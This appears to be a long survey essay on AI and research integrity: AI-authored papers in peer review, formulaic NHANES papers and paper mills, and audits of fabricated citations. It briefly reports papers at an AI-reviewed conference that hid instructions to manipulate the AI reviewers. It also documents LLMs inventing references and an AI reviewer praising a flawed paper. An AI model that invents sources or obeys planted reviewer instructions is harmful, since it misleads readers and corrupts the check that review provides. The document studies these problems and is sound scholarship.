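Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on accepted and on rejected papers. The last column matters most because o4-mini could not have seen the 2025 decisions during training. The model did as well as people by this measure, though people did not do very well. The second NeurIPS committee accepted only 99 of the 206 papers that the first had accepted.

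The two also made opposite mistakes. The human committee turned away many papers that its counterpart liked, while the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of those that ICLR had rejected. The second mistake is worse for a check meant to keep bad papers out, but how often the model makes it depends partly on its instructions. In a smaller trial, when the team told the model to reject papers if uncertain, it accepted only 18% of the papers that ICLR had rejected and turned away 41% of those that ICLR had accepted.

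Lu and colleagues then used the Automated Reviewer to compare papers that the AI Scientist had written with different LLMs, from GPT-4 to models released in 2025. Papers written with newer models scored higher, and the release date accounted for about half of the variation. Scores also rose when the system ran more experiments per paper. Sakana AI (2026) called the improvement with newer models a scaling law and expected much more capable versions to follow. But the Automated Reviewer is an LLM that reads only the finished manuscript, not the code, so the higher scores of newer models could reflect better experiments or just more persuasive writing.

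### A conference with AI authors and AI reviewers

In October 2025 researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI held Agents4Science, an online conference where every paper had an AI system as first author. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, report that it received 315 submissions, 253 of them complete. Three LLMs reviewed each one, human experts read the 79 with the best scores, and the organisers accepted 48.

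On a scale from 1 to 6, the three AI reviewers' scores averaged 2.3 for GPT-5, 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 79 papers that experts also scored, GPT-5's scores differed from the expert's by an average of 0.9 points and Gemini's by 2.7. Gemini's review described one paper as "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only the favourable results. The AI reviewers also caught real errors, such as a statistic that was 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in the table. No expert read the papers that the AI reviewers scored low, so their accuracy on those papers is unknown.

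An automated check found that 56% of the submissions had at least one reference it could not match to any real work. The organisers also caught two papers with hidden instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers.

Bianchi and colleagues suggest that better papers had more human involvement. Authors described 23.3% of all submissions as almost entirely the work of AI at every stage, but only 14.9% of the accepted ones. With 48 accepted papers, that gap amounts to about four papers and could easily be chance. The share of papers in which AI did most of the work at every stage was nearly the same among submissions (56.7%) and accepted papers (55.3%).

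Raffaele Ciriello, who studies information systems at the University of Sydney, rejected the idea entirely. He wrote that "science is not a factory that converts data into conclusions" but a human enterprise of interpretation, judgement and critique. Better AI papers would not answer this objection, because it is about what science is rather than how well machines do it. A patient who needs a migraine drug would probably care more about whether the conclusion is right than about what counts as science.

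### What changed in 2026

Systems improved quickly after these tests. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, September 2026) presented a Google system that works on problems from recent papers at leading venues. The system beat the best human result on 86 of 107 problems, with an average improvement of 25% across the set. An audit re-ran the code behind its papers and reproduced the reported numbers. None of the papers' 1,814 references was invented, in sharp contrast to Agents4Science a year earlier.

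The system's papers also scored higher on average than papers that ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2025 had accepted. This comparison is much weaker evidence than the results, because both judges were AI reviewers and *ScientistTwo* used only five accepted papers to represent ICLR. One of the judges was the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had found untrustworthy on its own; reviewers who could also see the material behind a paper found failures.

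There is less evidence from human reviewers at main venues. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of work up to June 2026, reports that a machine-written paper can cost as little as $15, but concludes that fully autonomous systems did not yet consistently meet the standards of major venues. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) reports that a paper on training neural networks that its system helped produce became a main talk at the ALIFE 2026 conference after outside peer review. People had thoroughly checked and edited that manuscript, so it counts as AI-assisted.

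Repeating Sakana's test at a main conference would require an exception to the rules, because journals and conferences generally do not allow AI authors. Some AI-led papers go to separate venues instead. A NeurIPS 2026 workshop on autonomous research set up a track for them, with AI reviewers, who may share the AI authors' blind spots. At Agents4Science, OpenAI's GPT models contributed to 62.5% of the accepted papers, and one of those models was also a reviewer.

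### What passing review is evidence of

AI can do publishable research, and passing review is only weak evidence that a result is sound. Sakana's workshop test mainly supports the second conclusion. If half of the submissions to a workshop are sound and reviewers accept all the sound ones, they must also accept 40% of the unsound ones to reach an acceptance rate of 70%. Acceptance then multiplies the odds that a paper is sound by at most 2.5, and real reviewers will do worse. The workshop's reviewers gave good scores to a paper that tested generalisation mostly on questions that were not new.

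ScientistTwo's code runs and beats published results, which is the better evidence for the first conclusion. But re-running code on a contaminated test set reproduces the contaminated number, so somebody also has to ask whether the experiment measures the right thing. *Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch* (2026), a physics paper that itself used an autonomous system, warns that an agent can do well on a convenient measure without addressing the underlying mechanism. It argues that people should continue to decide which conjectures deserve pursuit and what evidence would change their minds.

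### Who answers for the claim

Hull's defence of science depended on scientists having reputations to lose. An AI system has none, so the usual rule is that the people who put their names on a paper are responsible for all of it, however they produced it. Sakana's team took that responsibility by reading the code, publishing the flaws and marking its papers as AI-generated. But that took several experts who wanted to know what was wrong, and an author who only wants another publication has no such motive.

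In August 2026, Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, tested whether authors could answer questions about their papers. As the Chinese technology site 机器之心 reported in *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), he picked ten submissions that he would otherwise have rejected without review and asked to talk to the authors. Authors came to discuss seven of the papers. For three, they could not answer basic questions, such as what problem the paper addressed or where it supported a claim in its abstract. For three more, they understood the general idea but struggled with the details. Only one author answered every question, and that author admitted that the paper contained a major error.

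These papers were already heading for rejection, so the results can't be generalized to all submissions. Two of the authors who had failed the basic questions later sent written answers, which a detection program classified as entirely AI-generated. A model may well explain a paper better than the person who signed it, but it cannot bear the consequences if the paper is wrong. An author who doesn't understand the paper also cannot tell whether the model's explanation is right.

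The interviews took Shah 20 to 25 hours, far too long to do for every submission. He and three colleagues have since developed greCAPTCHA, a supervised exam that generates questions about an author's own paper. In a trial with 31 researchers, it was fairly good at distinguishing people answering about their own work from those answering about an unfamiliar paper, but even at its best it misclassified about one genuine author in five. Some participants objected that they were asked about parts their co-authors had done. Hardwig thought this division of labour was unavoidable.

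The NeurIPS 2026 position paper track publishes arguments instead of experiments, and its chairs put the burden of proof on authors. They required people to write the papers themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. NeurIPS (2026) explained that an author who submits AI-generated text leaves reviewers with the work of verifying it. The chairs rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, under this rule. For another 123, they let authors show, with earlier versions of the manuscript, that the ideas predated the AI's edits and that a person had checked the result.

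## Formulaic health papers and paper mills

The AI Scientist had to devise an experiment and run it for hours before it could write a paper. Health researchers can skip that stage because governments and hospitals have already collected data on huge numbers of people, and one statistical template fits thousands of questions. Since 2022, the number of papers that appear to follow such templates has risen very fast. These papers usually describe real people, unlike the invented bixonimania trial, and their arithmetic is often correct.

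### How to make a paper from a survey

Much of the evidence concerns the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which the US government uses to track the health of its population. Each two-year cycle combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests of about 10,000 people, and the latest covers more than 700 variables. Anyone can download the data, and free software fetches it ready for analysis.

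An author chooses one exposure, such as vitamin D in the blood, and one outcome, such as depression. A logistic regression then estimates how the odds of depression change with vitamin D, first without and then with adjustments for factors such as age, sex and smoking. If the p-value (the probability of an association at least this strong if the two were unrelated) is below 5%, an LLM can write the paper around the result. Otherwise the author can try another exposure. Mainous (2025), in *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science*, suspects that some groups correlate all the survey's variables with one another without any hypothesis. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, found that an LLM could help them turn a published NHANES paper into an apparently new one in about two hours.

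With 100 exposures and 20 outcomes, there are 2,000 pairs to test. Even if no exposure is related to any outcome, a 5% threshold yields about 100 false findings, and each can become a paper. The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 2,000 = 0.000025. At that threshold, the whole search yields 0.05 false findings on average, or one for every 20 searches. But readers can apply this correction only if they know how many tests the author ran, and a templated paper reports only one.

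In practice some of the pairs will be related. Suppose 100 are, and the regression detects 80% of those. The search then produces 80 true findings and 95 false ones (5% of the other 1,900), so more than half of the resulting papers are wrong. The stricter threshold would remove nearly all the false findings, but it would also miss some true ones.

Authors can produce still more findings by choosing which survey years or age groups to include. If someone tested an unrelated pair of variables in ten separate subsets, the chance of at least one p-value below 5% would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real subsets overlap, which lowers the figure.

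No threshold helps when an association is real but has another explanation. Maupin and colleagues describe an NHANES analysis in which the link between low vitamin D and depression disappeared once the researchers adjusted for diet quality and whether people could afford enough food. Three other NHANES papers reported the link without those adjustments. On Google Scholar, those three had 30 citations in total, while the more careful analysis had two. Greenberg found a similar imbalance in citations in research on muscle disease.

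### The rise in NHANES papers

Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for NHANES papers that linked a single predictor to a health condition. They found 341 published from January 2014 to early October 2024. Journals published an average of four a year up to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in the part of 2024 searched. Authors at Chinese institutions led 292 of the 316 papers published from 2021 on, compared with two of the 25 published before 2021.

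Depression was the most frequent subject, with 28 papers. Most proposed a different predictor, and none corrected for the tests in the other papers. Suchak and colleagues treated the papers as 28 tests of one question and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results accepted as significant. Only 13 of the 28 associations remained significant.

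That result depends on the correction method. The milder Benjamini–Hochberg correction would have kept all 28 associations, because it accepts any set of results whose p-values are all below the threshold. But 28 counts only the published associations, and nobody knows how many predictors researchers tried. If they tried 100, the milder correction would also leave just 13.

Suchak and colleagues also found that some authors left out data. Of 14 papers on one index of inflammation, 10 used only some of the available survey years. Two of these linked the index to diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other with data from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had diabetes data from 1999 to 2020. There can be good reasons to leave out years, but if a paper doesn't give one, readers can't rule out that its authors picked the years that gave the result they wanted.

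Maupin and colleagues identified 411 NHANES papers that studied the same exposure and outcome as another paper, with at most small differences in age range, sex or survey years. Twelve of these appeared in 2022 and 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Six papers in a single year linked chronic kidney disease to the oxidative balance score, a measure of diet and lifestyle. All six draw on the same survey, so someone who counts papers would wrongly conclude that five other teams had replicated the result.

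### Nine datasets with unexpected growth

In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in 36 health datasets. They used OpenAlex, a free index of research, to count the articles each year that mentioned each dataset in the title or abstract. They then used the counts for 2014 to 2022 to forecast later years, with a standard model that projects a series from its own past. For nine datasets, the 2025 count was above the forecast's 95% confidence interval. For these nine, they also checked whether titles had become more alike and whether the authors' countries had changed.

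| Dataset | Contents | Growth in papers, 2022 to 2025 | Title word with the largest rise (share of titles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC WONDER | US deaths and other public health statistics | 17.4× | "trends" (20% to 69%) |
| TriNetX | Hospital records | 8.0× | "trinetx" (4% to 22%) |
| FAERS | Reports of drug side effects | 5.6× | "faers" (26% to 55%) |
| FinnGen | Genes and health in Finland | 5.5× | "causal" (17% to 31%) |
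| Global Burden of Disease | Estimates of illness and death by country | 3.2× | "analysis" (21% to 42%) |
| CHARLS | Survey of older people in China | 2.9× | "charls" (9% to 29%) |
| NHANES | US health survey | 2.4× | "nhanes" (22% to 43%) |
| UK Biobank | Genes and health of British volunteers | 2.3× | "risk" (29% to 33%) |
| MIMIC | Intensive-care records | 2.3× | "mimic-iv" (8% to 29%) |

The nine datasets together accounted for 23,005 papers in 2025, three times the 7,655 of 2022. That exceeded the forecast by 11,577 papers, about half of the 2025 total. For comparison, the number of papers mentioning genomics grew 1.4-fold, and no word in their titles became more common by more than 2.5 percentage points.

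The case is much stronger for some datasets than for others. In 2025, 88% of CDC WONDER paper titles contained "mortality", and most of the papers used the same software and sequence of steps. For UK Biobank, no title word rose by more than four percentage points. "Plasma" was one of the words that rose, which may reflect the release of new blood-protein data. Spick and colleagues acknowledge that new data may account for some of the growth in UK Biobank papers.

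They are also cautious about blaming generative AI. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The number of papers on NHANES, FinnGen and the Global Burden of Disease departed from its earlier trend in 2023, but the change came only in 2024 for FAERS, and TriNetX and CDC WONDER had their largest acceleration in 2025. If chatbots alone were responsible, these changes should have come closer together. Perhaps authors discovered the datasets at different times, and LLMs then helped them write faster. Publication counts cannot show whether this happened, or whether the papers came from a business producing them in bulk or from many individuals with the same idea.

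Papers from China grew 4.2-fold across the nine datasets, compared with 1.9-fold for the rest of the world. But most of the growth in TriNetX papers came from the United States, where medical schools were the main source. CDC WONDER papers from Pakistan rose from one in 2022 to 553 in 2025.

The FAERS papers could harm patients directly. Doctors and patients report side effects to FAERS voluntarily, so the database cannot show how common a side effect is or whether the drug caused it. A templated paper that doesn't account for these limits could lead people to avoid a useful drug or trust a dangerous one.

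### The business of selling papers

Many doctors and academics need publications to be promoted, and paper mills sell them. *How criminal science publishing gangs damage the genesis of knowledge and technology* (Sabel and Seifert, 2021) describes scientists who ghostwrite papers for these customers. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of medical residents in southwest China in which 46.7% said they had bought or sold papers, let someone else write one for them, or written one for someone else.

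Mills write from templates to keep costs down. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes stock sentences in which only the technical terms change, along with invented data and recycled images. A mill may send one manuscript to several journals at once, and tends to return to journals that have accepted its work. It can charge more for a place in a journal with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite the journal's articles. Mills together earn tens of millions of dollars a year. After buying the company Hindawi, the publisher Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected mill papers and closed 19 journals.

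Some customers also pay for citations, and mills often cite their own papers. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) reports that an analysis of more than 33,000 cancer articles found inflated citation counts for thousands of them. The suspect papers were cited many times but had few readers.

Singer (2025) argues in *Confronting the inevitable* that AI is pushing the cost of one more fraudulent paper towards zero, while peer review remains expensive. Using public datasets also reduces a mill's risk of being caught. Readers have exposed many mill papers by noticing the same image in two unrelated studies, but a regression on real NHANES data contains no fabricated image to find. Suchak and colleagues think it plausible that mills use such data partly for this reason, though they do not attribute any of the 341 papers to a mill.

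### Editors, brokers and the growth of fraud

Richardson and colleagues showed that some of this fraud had help from inside journals. PLOS ONE names the editor who handled each paper, so they could look for editors whose accepted papers were later retracted, or criticised on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research, far more often than chance would explain. They identified 45 editors, some through this pattern and some because their own submissions went unusually often to the suspect editors. These 45 were 0.25% of the journal's editors and had handled 1.3% of its papers, but 30.2% of those it retracted. Twenty-five of them had also written papers that the journal retracted. Members of one group, active from 2020 to 2023, sent most of their own submissions to one another. Richardson and colleagues could not tell whether these editors worked with a commercial mill or just did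 each other favours, but in either case peer review was no longer an independent check on the authors.

Other businesses act as brokers between authors and journals. The Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA) lists journals in which it guarantees publication. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. One journal on it, about HIV/AIDS care, published an article about roasting hazelnuts. Scopus, a large index of research, can remove a journal for poor editorial standards, which makes the journal far less useful to authors whose employers count only indexed papers. Scopus later removed a third of the indexed journals that ARDA had listed in 2020, compared with 0.5% of all journals in the index. ARDA dropped the removed journals from its list and added new ones.

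Richardson and colleagues estimate that the number of suspected mill papers doubled every 1.5 years, while retractions doubled every 3.3 years and all scientific papers every 15 years. Journals had retracted only 28.7% of the suspected mill papers that the team could trace in OpenAlex. Part of the growth may come from more people looking for mill papers, because the data include only papers that somebody has already caught. LLMs cannot have started the growth, since nearly 80% of the papers that the team linked through shared images date from 2016 to 2020.

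### Screening 2.6 million cancer papers

Scancar and colleagues tried to find undetected paper-mill papers. They took 2,202 cancer papers that journals had retracted as suspected mill products and the same number of presumably genuine ones. They trained BERT, a language model much smaller than those behind chatbots, on the titles and abstracts of most of these papers to tell the two groups apart. The model scores each sentence and flags a paper based on the average score.

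In a test on 551 papers held back from training, the classifier identified 87% of the mill papers and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. In a second test, it flagged 87% of 3,094 papers in which image experts had found signs of manipulation, and wrongly flagged 1% of the comparison papers. It also flagged 72% of 873 papers in which earlier studies had found problems with genetic sequences or cell lines. The classifier had no access to that information, so this is good evidence that it detects more than an awkward style.

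The team then applied the classifier to 2,647,471 cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024 and flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87%. The share rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to over 15% in the early 2020s. Even in the top tenth of journals by impact factor, the share passed 10% in 2022. The number of flagged papers fell slightly after 2022. Publishers may have begun to keep mill papers out, or mills may have switched from their old templates to AI-written text that the classifier doesn't detect. PubMed, the database the team used, was also slow to list the newest papers, which may explain some of the fall.

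A flag means only that a paper's title and abstract resemble those of retracted mill papers. If 100 of every 1,000 cancer papers came from mills, the classifier would catch 87 of them. At the error rate from the first test, it would also flag about 39 of the 900 genuine papers, so roughly 30% of its flags would be wrong. At the error rate from the second test, about 8% would be wrong.

The real error rate could be higher than in either test for researchers in China, where the classifier flagged 36% of papers, compared with 2% in the United States. The genuine papers in the training set came mainly from Nordic countries, Taiwan and four leading journals. Only 101 came from Chinese institutions, all in those four journals, so the classifier was trained on almost no ordinary, honest work from Chinese hospitals. The mill papers it missed are little evidence of whether it is biased. Scancar and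 colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that 90% of them had Chinese first authors, but judging by the make-up of the test sets, about 90% of all the mill papers in them came from China.

### Defences

Three journals now use the classifier on cancer manuscripts. Their editors investigate each flag and never reject a paper because of a flag alone. A flag is more likely to be correct when mill papers make up a larger share of submissions, and reported shares range from 2% to 46%. With the error rates from the first test, about 29% of flags would be correct at the low end and 94% at the high end. The classifier probably wouldn't help much against NHANES papers, because it flagged under 2% of epidemiology papers and was slightly more likely to miss mill papers in that field.

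Publishers have responded to formulaic health papers with stricter rules. Frontiers acknowledges in *Cutting through fast-churn science* (2025) that adequate checks for redundant papers did not exist in 2024. PLOS, the publisher of PLOS ONE, now applies common standards on the research question and the age of the data. NYU's *Journals and Publishers Crack Down on Research From Open Health Data Sets* describes two major publishers that automatically reject most papers based on open health datasets. Rumi Chunara, an NYU researcher who sometimes uses such data, considers this reasonable. But automatic rejection penalises careful researchers who cannot afford to collect their own data, and Maupin and colleagues warn that it may have diverted weak papers to other journals.

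Spick and colleagues would go further and restrict access to the data, requiring researchers to apply for it and register their analysis plan in advance. For NHANES, there is a legal obstacle. The National Center for Health Statistics, which runs the survey, replied to the general concern in January 2026 by pointing out that US law requires federal agencies to make data public by default, and that responsibility for sound analysis lies with the researchers and the journals (NCHS 2026).

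Restricting access may not help much by itself. CHARLS and MIMIC already require an application or credentials, and TriNetX requires an institutional licence, yet all three are among the nine datasets. The number of papers using the Cancer Genome Atlas fell between 2022 and 2025, even though researchers can access it through an automated interface.

Access controls also make it harder to check other people's work. Lumbard and Routledge (2025), in *Open science and transparency are our strongest tools*, call open data a frontline defence against misconduct. Maupin, Spick and Geifman (2025), in *Safeguarding open science from exploitative practices*, reply that the same data fuel AI-assisted mass production of papers. Each is right about a different kind of fraud. A mill that invents patients has trouble if a journal demands the raw data. But someone who has tested 2,000 pairs of variables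 in NHANES can share everything, and anyone who repeats the published regression will get the published result.

Preregistration addresses that problem more directly, because an author who must name the exposure, outcome, survey years and method before seeing the data cannot later pick the combination that gives the best result. But if anyone can download the dataset, an author can run all 2,000 tests first and then register the best result as a prediction. Preregistration is therefore most useful when combined with controlled access, where the data holder releases only the variables in the plan and records each request. Genetics researchers once published many associations that others could not reproduce, and the field responded with much stricter significance thresholds, pooled analyses and preregistration. Journals could likewise require NHANES authors to confirm a result in a second,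 independent dataset. This would not require restricting access to the survey.

None of this reduces the demand for publications. *Modelling science trustworthiness under publish or perish pressure* (2018) mathematically models researchers competing for grants. With the paper's chosen values, funders would have to detect about 77% of fraud before unethical researchers began to lose their share of the money. That threshold is specific to the model, but journals have retracted fewer than a third of the papers that experts already suspect came from mills. In the model, more funding also helped by lowering the number of publications needed to win a grant.

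Publishers have mixed motives too, because their commercial models reward volume, as The Scholarly Kitchen's *Quality Over Quantity* (2026) notes. Richardson and colleagues want separate bodies to detect fraud, investigate it and impose penalties, so that journals and universities no longer judge cases in which they have an interest. Universities and hospitals could also stop counting papers when they decide on promotions. Richardson and colleagues expect incentives to change slowly, because many of the people who would have to agree to the changes benefit from the present system.

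## References to papers that do not exist

An LLM can cite a result that nobody ever obtained. Nature (2026) describes how the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac came across a reference with a title close to that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published. But the reference listed *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to a paper, did not lead to his preprint.

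An author who cites a paper implies that it exists and supports the sentence citing it. Readers can then look up the evidence, and the author doesn't have to repeat the argument. If the paper doesn't exist, readers who search for it waste their time, but most readers don't search and mistake an unsupported statement for a supported one.

### Why models invent references

An LLM writes a reference as it writes any other text, by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Its training data contains millions of references that list surnames, years, titles and journals in a regular order, but most individual papers turn up only a few times. If an author asks for a source on some surgical technique, the model can produce the surnames of real surgeons, a title in the usual vocabulary and a suitable journal, whether or not a paper with all three exists. A model without a search tool can't look the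 paper up.

*Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) tested how well models can name a paper's authors. The models made more mistakes on papers with fewer citations. This pattern was stronger for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 than for the older GPT-4o, which suggests newer models have improved mainly on well-known work.

The models often had the information they failed to produce. For 93.9% of the papers whose authors they largely failed to recall, they picked the right team from a list, though a list makes the task easier. People also recognise names they can't recall, but they usually notice when a name won't come, while a model tends to write one down anyway.

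### How often current models do it

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models released between March 2023 and May 2026. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it in full, with an identifier. The models had no web search. The researchers then searched four indexes for the title of each reference the models supplied.

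Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that none of the indexes contained. For the five models released in 2026, the share was 35.3%. Ministral 3B, a very small model, invented 98.4% of its references. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined 52.1% of the requests and invented 21.3% of the references it did give. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and invented 13.0%.

Models that named a real paper often cited it incorrectly. When a response gave a real title and a working identifier, the journal and the year were each right more than 95% of the time, but the author list was right only 51.7% of the time. When the list was wrong, the model had typically given the correct first author and invented the others. No model got every detail right in more than 54.6% of its responses.

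These rates are probably higher than those in ordinary use. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was one the team had already identified as fabricated, so the models had to find a source for a sentence that may never have had one. Declining would often have been the best response, but only two of the 26 models declined regularly.

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated a 2023 study in which 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist. With the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation, although some other models still did. This result is much more favourable than that of the 26-model test, but these two models are newer than any in that test and the task is easier. A model writing a review can choose works that appear often in its training data, while a model filling a citation gap in someone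 else's paragraph may need an obscure one.

An author who asks one of the best models of late 2026 to review a familiar topic will therefore seldom get an invented reference. But many authors use older or cheaper models, and the published literature still contains references that earlier models invented.

### An audit of 111 million references

Non-existent references are hard to count because a work that is missing from every index may still exist. It may be a book chapter or an article in a small journal, or software may have garbled its title. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, avoided this problem by measuring how much the share of references they could not match to any real work had grown since LLMs came into wide use. This did not require them to classify individual references.

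Their 111 million references came from about 2.5 million papers in four repositories. Three are preprint servers: arXiv for physics, mathematics and computing, bioRxiv for biology, and SSRN for social science and law. The fourth, PubMed Central, is a free archive of biomedical journal articles, from which they took a 10% sample.

The team first searched for each title in a database built from two large indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of the references. An LLM then removed entries that were not academic works, such as web pages, which left 2.33% unmatched. Correcting badly extracted titles brought this down to 1.54%. Finally, the team searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles and accepted a reference as real if they found a clear match or if several papers consistently cited a work with that title.

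The share of references still unmatched was roughly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues assume that typing errors and gaps in the indexes still produce unmatched references at the earlier rate, and that LLMs invented the rest. Suppose, in round numbers, that 1.0% of references had no match before LLMs and 1.3% have none now. Then an estimated 0.3% of references are invented, and an unmatched reference has a 0.3/1.3, or 23%, chance of being one of them.

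| Repository | Estimated share of references invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The data end in August 2025. If the trends continued to December, the four repositories gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

Zhao and colleagues found that most of the invented references were in papers whose other references are real, rather than in wholly machine-written papers posted by a few authors. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to a tenth of the list) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. This pattern would be expected if authors accept a batch of suggestions from an LLM and check only some of them.

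There is good but indirect evidence that LLMs caused most of the rise. The estimated use of LLMs in abstracts correlates with the rate of invented references, both across arXiv's subfields (r = 0.441) and across individual papers. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. The time between submission and publication explains part of that delay in journals, but not on arXiv, where authors can post a preprint within days. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the cause was a new generation of AI research assistants that searched for sources and inserted the citations themselves.

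Small teams and newcomers were more likely to cite papers that do not exist. People who don't know a field's literature have more trouble spotting a false title. On arXiv, last authors on papers with invented references had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on similar papers without them. On SSRN, the difference was 73.2%. By 2025 their output had risen so much that the gap had largely closed.

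### Past moderators, reviewers and indexes

Zhao and colleagues also had access to 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, an estimated 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were invented, several times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they probably rejected these papers for other faults. They rejected only a minority of submissions, and an estimated 78.8% of invented references passed moderation.

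Peer review did no better. The team traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Leading journals had fewer of them than the weakest journals, but across the broad range in between, the rate had no clear relationship with impact. Reviewers look for flaws in the study and can easily miss one false reference among fifty, particularly if they don't know that part of the literature.

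Google Scholar creates records for works that appear only in other papers' references, so an invented reference can get its own record once the paper citing it is online. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that correspond to no real publication. An author who searches for the title may find a record and a list of papers that cite it, and reasonably conclude that the work exists.

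References to nonexistent papers are older than chatbots. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, Tay (2025) examined one that looked like typical LLM output because it credited two real researchers with a paper close to their actual interests. But papers dated 2019 and 2021 had already cited it. LLMs have added more of these references to a citation system that was already spreading them.

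Phantom entries can also cause the audit to miss invented references, because Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if several papers cited it. They also warn that future models may learn invented references from published papers. There is little sign of this so far. When the 26-model test used published passages that had contained a fabricated reference, the models almost never reproduced it and generally invented a different one.

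### The Lancet audit

Maxim Topaz, a health AI researcher at Columbia University, began counting fabricated references after nearly publishing one. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and had checked every reference because he knew that such tools invent sources. A journal editor still found a false one that the chatbot had added, Topaz told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily.

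In *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) audited 2,471,758 papers that PubMed Central had made openly available from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. Unlike Zhao's team, they tried to identify individual fabrications. For each of the 97.1 million references with a PubMed identifier, they looked up the paper the identifier belonged to and compared its title with the one in the reference.

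Most mismatches are innocent, as when someone shortens a title or copies the wrong number. The team removed such cases with automatic filters and an LLM, then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It counted a title as fabricated if none of them listed it. Three reviewers who did not know how the system had classified the entries checked a sample of 500 and found its precision to be 91%, so about one in eleven of the entries it flagged as fabricated was wrongly flagged. The team did not measure how many fabrications the system missed.

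The review found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one. By 2025 the figure was one in 458, and for papers from January and early February 2026 it was one in 277. As in Zhao's data, most affected papers had very few. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that 2,564 had one or two. At the other extreme, 18 of the 30 references checked in a 2025 paper on urinary surgery were fabricated. Each fabricated reference fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors.

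Topaz acknowledged to Fortune (2026) that the audit does not show that an LLM wrote all of these references. Some look like the work of a paper mill. Two people appeared as core coauthors on 11 papers in a single surgical journal in one year. Those papers contained 15 fabricated references on subjects as unrelated as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria.

At the time of the audit, journals had corrected or retracted about 45 of the affected papers and had done neither for the other 98.4%. "Most people assume someone is checking," Topaz told ThePrint. Some of the papers were only weeks old, and retractions are slow, so the 98.4% figure will fall a little by itself. But editors can act only on problems that someone has reported, and few readers look up references.

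Retraction Watch, a website that reports on withdrawn papers, describes a reader who searched for all 14 references in an article in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*, a Springer Nature journal, and found that 12 did not exist. The author said the references had been submitted in error and offered a replacement list, which also contained non-existent sources. The sources in a third list were real, but that list does not show where the statements in the article originally came from.

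### Why the two audits disagree

Both teams examined PubMed Central. Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabrications among 97.1 million references, or 0.0042% (one in 24,000). Zhao and colleagues estimated a rate about 65 times as high, 0.27% (one in 370). Zhao's estimate for August 2025 alone is twice the number of fabrications that Topaz's Lancet audit found in more than three years.

The two figures differ partly because they cover different periods. The Lancet average includes 2023, when fabricated references were rare, while Zhao's figure is for a single month in 2025. In the last quarter of 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. They checked about 39 references per paper, so about 0.013% of the references were fabricated. Zhao's figure is still about twenty times higher.

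Most of the rest probably comes from the requirement for a PubMed identifier. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the Lancet team could detect it only if the reference carried a real paper's number, either because an LLM had made up the number or because someone had attached the wrong one. An invented reference without a number was among the 23% of references that the team left out. The team describes these as mostly websites, books and reports, which is no doubt true, but the two audits would agree if only 1.1% of them were invented papers (0.26% of all references divided by 23%).

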